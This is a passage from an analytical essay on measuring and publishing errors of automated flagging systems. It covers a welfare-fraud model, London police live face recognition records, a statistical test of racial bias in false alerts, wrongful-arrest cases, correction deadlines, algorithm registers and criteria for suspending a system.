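| Flagged | 6,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Reviewed by a person | 6,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Set aside on review | 2,400 | 1,700 | 700 |
| Benefit stopped or money demanded back | 1,500 | 1,150 | 350 |
| Of those, cleared so far | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Precision before review (400 flags audited per group) | 37% (34–41%) | 40% (35–45%) | 30% (26–34%) |
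| Innocent people flagged | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Missed cases (1,000 unflagged people audited per group) | 970 (400–2,000) | 780 (250–1,800) | 190 (60–450) |
| Median time from complaint to correction | 34 days | 31 days | 44 days |
| Money wrongly taken, and repaid so far | €126,000, €118,000 | €84,000, €80,000 | €42,000, €38,000 |
| Changes during the year | Threshold raised from 0.55 to 0.60 on 1 June | | |

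This page shows that about 3,760 of the 6,000 flags were wrong, but reviewers set aside only 2,400, so at least 1,360 wrong flags got through. Innocent non-citizens were more likely to be flagged than innocent citizens, and those who complained waited longer for a correction. Some appeals take years, so the 90 people cleared so far are a minimum, and the office should keep updating the page for each past year.

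It should also publish separate figures for the months before and after the threshold changed. London's police ran their live cameras at a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, at 0.62 for two weeks in July and at 0.64 from 25 July, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the force's policy. From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false, but none of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was. A single rate for 2024 would hide that difference. The dates also show that the low error rate of 2024–25 came from a threshold of 0.64, so it was wrong to compare it with laboratory results at 0.6.

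### London's record of each deployment

The Metropolitan Police record for 2026 is unusually detailed. For each of 295 deployments up to 16 October, it lists the place, the watchlist size, the threshold, the alerts, their outcomes and an estimate of the number of faces scanned.

| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricklewood, 3 August | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.03% | 17% |
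| All deployments | about 4.6 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |

The force publishes only the rate of false alerts per face scanned, and it should also publish the rate per alert. One false alert in Cricklewood looks negligible as a share of faces scanned, although it was one of only six alerts that day. A single day is too short to judge the system, but over the whole record the rate per alert is still about 1,600 times the rate per face.

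Some rows contain errors or gaps. At King's Cross on 16 May, the cameras raised three alerts and police made three arrests, but the columns for true and false alerts all contain zeros. This was apparently the force's first use of live face recognition at a protest, which Statewatch's *England* (2026) places in the borough of Camden in mid-May. Seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September also have no classification, and three more are missing from rows for Streatham and Marble Arch. The printed false alert rate for Uxbridge is about a hundred times too low.

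These are probably typing errors. Seven of the 13 unclassified alerts may well have been right, since King's Cross and Bromley together recorded seven arrests. But 13 alerts without a result are a serious gap when a force reports only 17 errors in nine months. A spreadsheet could catch such rows before publication.

### Who decides that an alert was true

Under College of Policing guidance, the force itself decides whether an alert is true, by judging whether the camera image and the watchlist image show the same person. The alert becomes a *confirmed* true alert only when officers have spoken to the person and established that the match was right. London's record lists 49 "true alerts unconfirmed". If all 49 were wrong, 2.3% of alerts were false instead of 0.6%. That is unlikely, because officers thought the pictures matched, but they would also tend to think so when the person was a lookalike.

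An arrest usually leads to a proper identity check, so the 1,496 arrests in the record probably include few people the system misidentified. The 1,051 alerts marked "no action" are harder to interpret. Officers may have lost the person in the crowd, found that the person was obeying a court order, or stopped the wrong person. In Cricklewood, the outcomes were two arrests, one "other" and three "no action", so the false alert was presumably one of the three marked "no action".

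Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged in the force's 2024–25 report were not wanted for arrest. Such alerts can still be useful, because the lists include people under court orders whom police want to check. The Metropolitan Police described one such check, which found a convicted stalker using a private browsing app that a court had forbidden, and he went to prison. The record should give a reason for each "no action" so that readers can tell useful checks from wasted ones.

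The column for unconfirmed false alerts contains zero in every row. In 2025, four of 12 false alerts led to no contact between police and the person. Either officers spoke to all 17 people wrongly flagged in 2026, or the force doesn't use the column as its name suggests. To check the classifications, the force could have an outside examiner judge a random sample of alerts without seeing the officers' decision. The force would have to keep those images for longer, so a small sample would better protect privacy.

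Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, criticises the force's secrecy more broadly in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). She says the force isn't open about the true cost of its deployments, and the record contains no costs. It also has no figures by ethnicity, age or sex, and no information about people on the list who walked past unnoticed.

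### Eight Black people among ten false alerts

London's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people from September 2024 to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. The police said that any imbalances were "not statistically significant", the BBC reports. The quoted statement doesn't specify a test or give the share of Black people among those who passed the cameras, a figure anyone would need to repeat the test.

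It is still possible to try several shares. Suppose the software is equally likely to make a mistake about anyone who walks past, and that a share *p* of passers-by are Black. The probability that at least eight of ten wrongly flagged people are Black is then

45 × *p*^8 × (1 − *p*)^2 + 10 × *p*^9 × (1 − *p*) + *p*^10

| Assumed share of Black passers-by | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
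| 15% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the imbalance is significant unless about half of the passers-by were Black. (A two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction, lowers this to about 44%.)

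The force's figure of half seems too high. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) names three places with large Black populations where the force used the cameras in 2024. Black people made up 40%, 36% and 34% of residents there, and nearly half of that year's deployments were in areas where the Black share was no higher than average. The comparison is imperfect because these figures count residents rather than passers-by and are for a different year from the force's claim.

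The force may have run a different test. Software mostly confuses people who look alike, so the make-up of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged. Suppose 40% of passers-by and 60% of the people on the watchlist are Black. Suppose also that the software only confuses two Black people or two people who aren't Black, and is equally likely to confuse any such pair. Half of all false alerts would then fall on Black passers-by, and eight out of ten would no longer be statistically significant. But each innocent Black passer-by would still be one and a half times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged. The force therefore needs to publish the make-up of its watchlists as well as that of the crowd.

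There is some evidence against strong bias in the software. A police witness told the High Court that the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and the claimants didn't dispute this. A pattern that people noticed only after seeing the data also calls for caution. If the force had compared five ethnic groups, it might reasonably have required a probability below 1%, and the result was 1.2%.

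But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If 40% of passers-by were Black, Black people were wrongly flagged about six times as often as other people, and with so few cases the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to nearly 60. The force could narrow this range by publishing the ethnicity of the 17 people falsely flagged in 2026. To estimate the share of Black passers-by, observers could count people during randomly chosen minutes, without storing any faces.

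### A correct match to an innocent man

A count of false alerts leaves out innocent people whom police put on the watchlist by mistake, because the cameras match them correctly.

Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer, may be one of them. *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* (Starkey, 2026) reports that police arrested him on Harlesden High Street in October 2025 after a live alert. They accused him of stealing £300 worth of furniture from Ikea that February. He had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft, and magistrates acquitted him in 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* that he spent 24 hours in custody.

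When asked about the arrest, the force talked about *retrospective* face recognition, which searches for a suspect from a picture. That suggests police had searched with the shop's footage, picked out McMahon's photograph and put it on the watchlist. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the lists consist mainly of custody photographs and that CCTV images aren't accurate enough to use. So the camera probably compared McMahon with a picture of himself. The force's reply doesn't confirm this, but the most likely explanation is that police wrongly put him on the watchlist.

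If it is correct, the cameras worked as intended, and the force's statistics would count McMahon's arrest as a success and include him among the people charged. If the camera instead confused him with another man on the list, a false alert led to his arrest. That would contradict the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, which states that none of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. The High Court judgment also gives a total of 12, but only up to 10 October. Either there were no more false alerts that year, or the force used an incomplete count and McMahon's arrest could fall in the missing weeks.

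Retailers using Facewatch's face recognition have also wrongly accused some shoppers of theft. Novara Media's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) quotes Facewatch's chief executive, who attributed such cases to "human error". That may be true, but a shopper ordered out of the store is harmed either way. An operator should count every innocent person its system leads staff to confront, whoever made the mistake.

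Police can't rely on alerts to find wrong entries on a watchlist, because most people on the list never pass a camera. A statistician at Britain's equality commission calculated that an average London deployment identified about nine people from a list of 15,537, or 0.06%. An auditor could instead draw 300 entries at random and check each person's picture, the reason for listing them and the evidence for that reason. If all 300 were sound, the share of wrong entries could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or 185 people on a list of 18,500.

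### Why complaints and lawsuits undercount errors

Many agencies learn about errors only when someone complains. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people and 400 of them find out. If a quarter of those complain and the agency upholds half of the complaints, it records 50 errors, or 5% of the true number. An agency that makes complaining harder will record fewer errors and so look more accurate.

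The success rate of complaints is a poor estimate of how often an agency flags people wrongly, because people with strong cases may be more likely to complain. An agency that loses half its appeals may be wrong about far fewer than half of the people it flags, or about more than half if the worst-affected people are too ill, poor or frightened to appeal.

A settlement can also end a case before a court decides whether there was an error. London's cameras flagged Shaun Thompson in February 2024 because he resembled his brother, who was on bail, accused of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued that May, but in December he withdrew his claim about the stop in return for a payment, so the High Court never ruled on it. The court's April 2026 judgment concerned only whether the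 force's new policy gave officers too much discretion. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found the policy lawful but stressed that they weren't judging the merits of the technology, so the force's victory isn't evidence that its error counts are right.

Lawsuits are also slow. A Kentucky judge did not let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit over his 2024 arrest go ahead until November 2026, ID Tech reports. An annual report published at the end of 2024 would have listed the arrest as a success.

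Complaints are still valuable because they show how errors happen. A random audit might have to check thousands of cases to find one person flagged because of a sibling's photograph. But the agency has to investigate what else the same fault affected. Robodebt's administrators instead corrected individual cases and continued the scheme.

### Telling people and putting errors right

People can't dispute a flag they don't know about. Before an agency takes adverse action against someone, it should tell them that software flagged them, what they were flagged for and which records the software used. Police may need to delay this when a warning would let a suspect destroy evidence, but they should set a date to reconsider the delay and tell the person once the reason for it has gone.

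In a criminal case, prosecutors should give the defence everything needed to question a match. That includes the original image, the full list of candidates with their scores, any failed searches, the name and version of the program, and its measured error rates. Courts in Maryland and Arizona have already dealt with face searches that the authorities disclosed late or left out. An agency can't hand over details its supplier keeps secret, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

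The person also needs someone who will look at the evidence. Liberty Investigates reports that when police went to arrest Alvi Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away, he offered proof of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The officers took him into custody anyway. A deadline for reviewing the evidence would at least have limited the delay. The deadlines below are illustrative.

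| Step after someone disputes a flag | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pause any further adverse action, unless there is separate evidence for it | 1 working day |
| Send the person the evidence | 5 working days |
| Have someone new decide the case | 20 working days |
| If the flag was wrong, repay the money and correct every linked record | 5 working days after the decision |

If the agency misses the third deadline, it should treat the flag as wrong until it can show otherwise. Someone in custody needs an answer within hours.

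Correcting linked records is easy to neglect. Choudhury's photograph was on file only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and his second wrongful arrest added another photograph. A Florida judge ordered the authorities to erase the case against "Nick", the innocent father caught up in a Jacksonville investigation, but Payne found that a police report still existed. An agency should log everyone who receives a flag, send each of them the correction and ask them to confirm that they have deleted the record.

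When an agency makes an error, it should return any money it took, with interest and without waiting for an application, and pay the costs the error caused, such as legal fees and lost wages. Nick's case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. If the agency doesn't pay, people may have to sue. Choudhury's claim against Thames Valley Police alleges false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Few people could prepare such a claim without a lawyer.

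### Public registers and reporting duties

Governments increasingly list their software in public registers, but the duties differ widely and rarely extend to error rates.

| | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A database of high-risk AI systems, and a duty on developers to report serious incidents to regulators | Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section |
| Netherlands | A national algorithm register, which began as a voluntary scheme | Agencies write their own descriptions |
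| UK | Published records of algorithms used by central government | Departments can withhold key figures, and local police forces are outside the scheme |
| US | Yearly inventories of AI used by federal agencies | City and county police are not included |

An entry in an algorithm register can be reassuring but give the public little information. Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model is still favorable even though the city abandoned the model, and Britain's entry for its benefit advances model omits how many people the model scores.

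The British government plans a public register of police AI that would describe how forces checked each tool's reliability. Statewatch reports that no further details have appeared. The government has also announced a Police Reform Bill that would set rules on face recognition and create a single regulator. If that regulator required every force to publish the same columns of data as London, with the gaps filled, outsiders could compare forces for the first time.

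Publishing the exact features of a fraud model could help fraudsters avoid it, and naming the people on a watchlist would warn them and harm those listed wrongly. But a fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing that 37% of flags were right. The EU should therefore be able to keep details of how a police system works in the closed section of its register while publishing how often the system is wrong. Each register entry could link to the one-page report.

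### When to suspend a system

Once an agency depends on a system, its managers will find reasons to keep it running, so they should decide before launch what would make them stop using it. The exact limits below are again illustrative.

| What happens | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A wrong flag leads to an arrest, a stopped payment or a debt without corroboration | Stops all such actions the same day and rechecks earlier ones |
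| The whole confidence interval for precision lies below the level the response requires | Switches to a milder response |
| Errors in one month exceed what chance could plausibly explain | Suspends the system until it finds the cause |
| An audit is three months late, or more than 1% of flags have no recorded result | Suspends the system until the records are complete |
| Someone changes the model, threshold or data without a test | Goes back to the last tested version |
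| More than a tenth of corrections miss their deadline | Raises no new flags until it has cleared the backlog |

London's record shows how to set the limit on monthly errors. The force recorded 17 false alerts in a little over nine months, or about 1.8 a month. At that rate, six or more would occur in about 1% of months, so a limit of six would cause a needless suspension about once every eight years. If the error rate quadrupled, the force would have a 72% chance of reaching the limit in the first month. A lower limit would detect a fault sooner but would interrupt a working system more often.

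The force's policy already gives the commander in charge "absolute discretion" to suspend or end a deployment. That is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't require the commander to stop after a set number of errors. Larger pauses have come from outside the police. Forces stopped using live face recognition for nearly two years after South Wales Police lost a case in the Court of Appeal in 2020, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

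Suspending a system also means missing the people it would have found. An agency can reduce that loss by returning to its previous method of choosing cases, if that method was any better. It can also keep the software running without investigating anyone because of its flags, so that auditors can look for the fault.

If a system is suspended when its errors exceed a limit, staff have a reason not to record them, so auditors who don't report to the system's managers should count the errors. The same auditors should decide when the system can restart. Before it does, the agency should find the cause, test the repair on new cases and contact everyone the fault may have affected.
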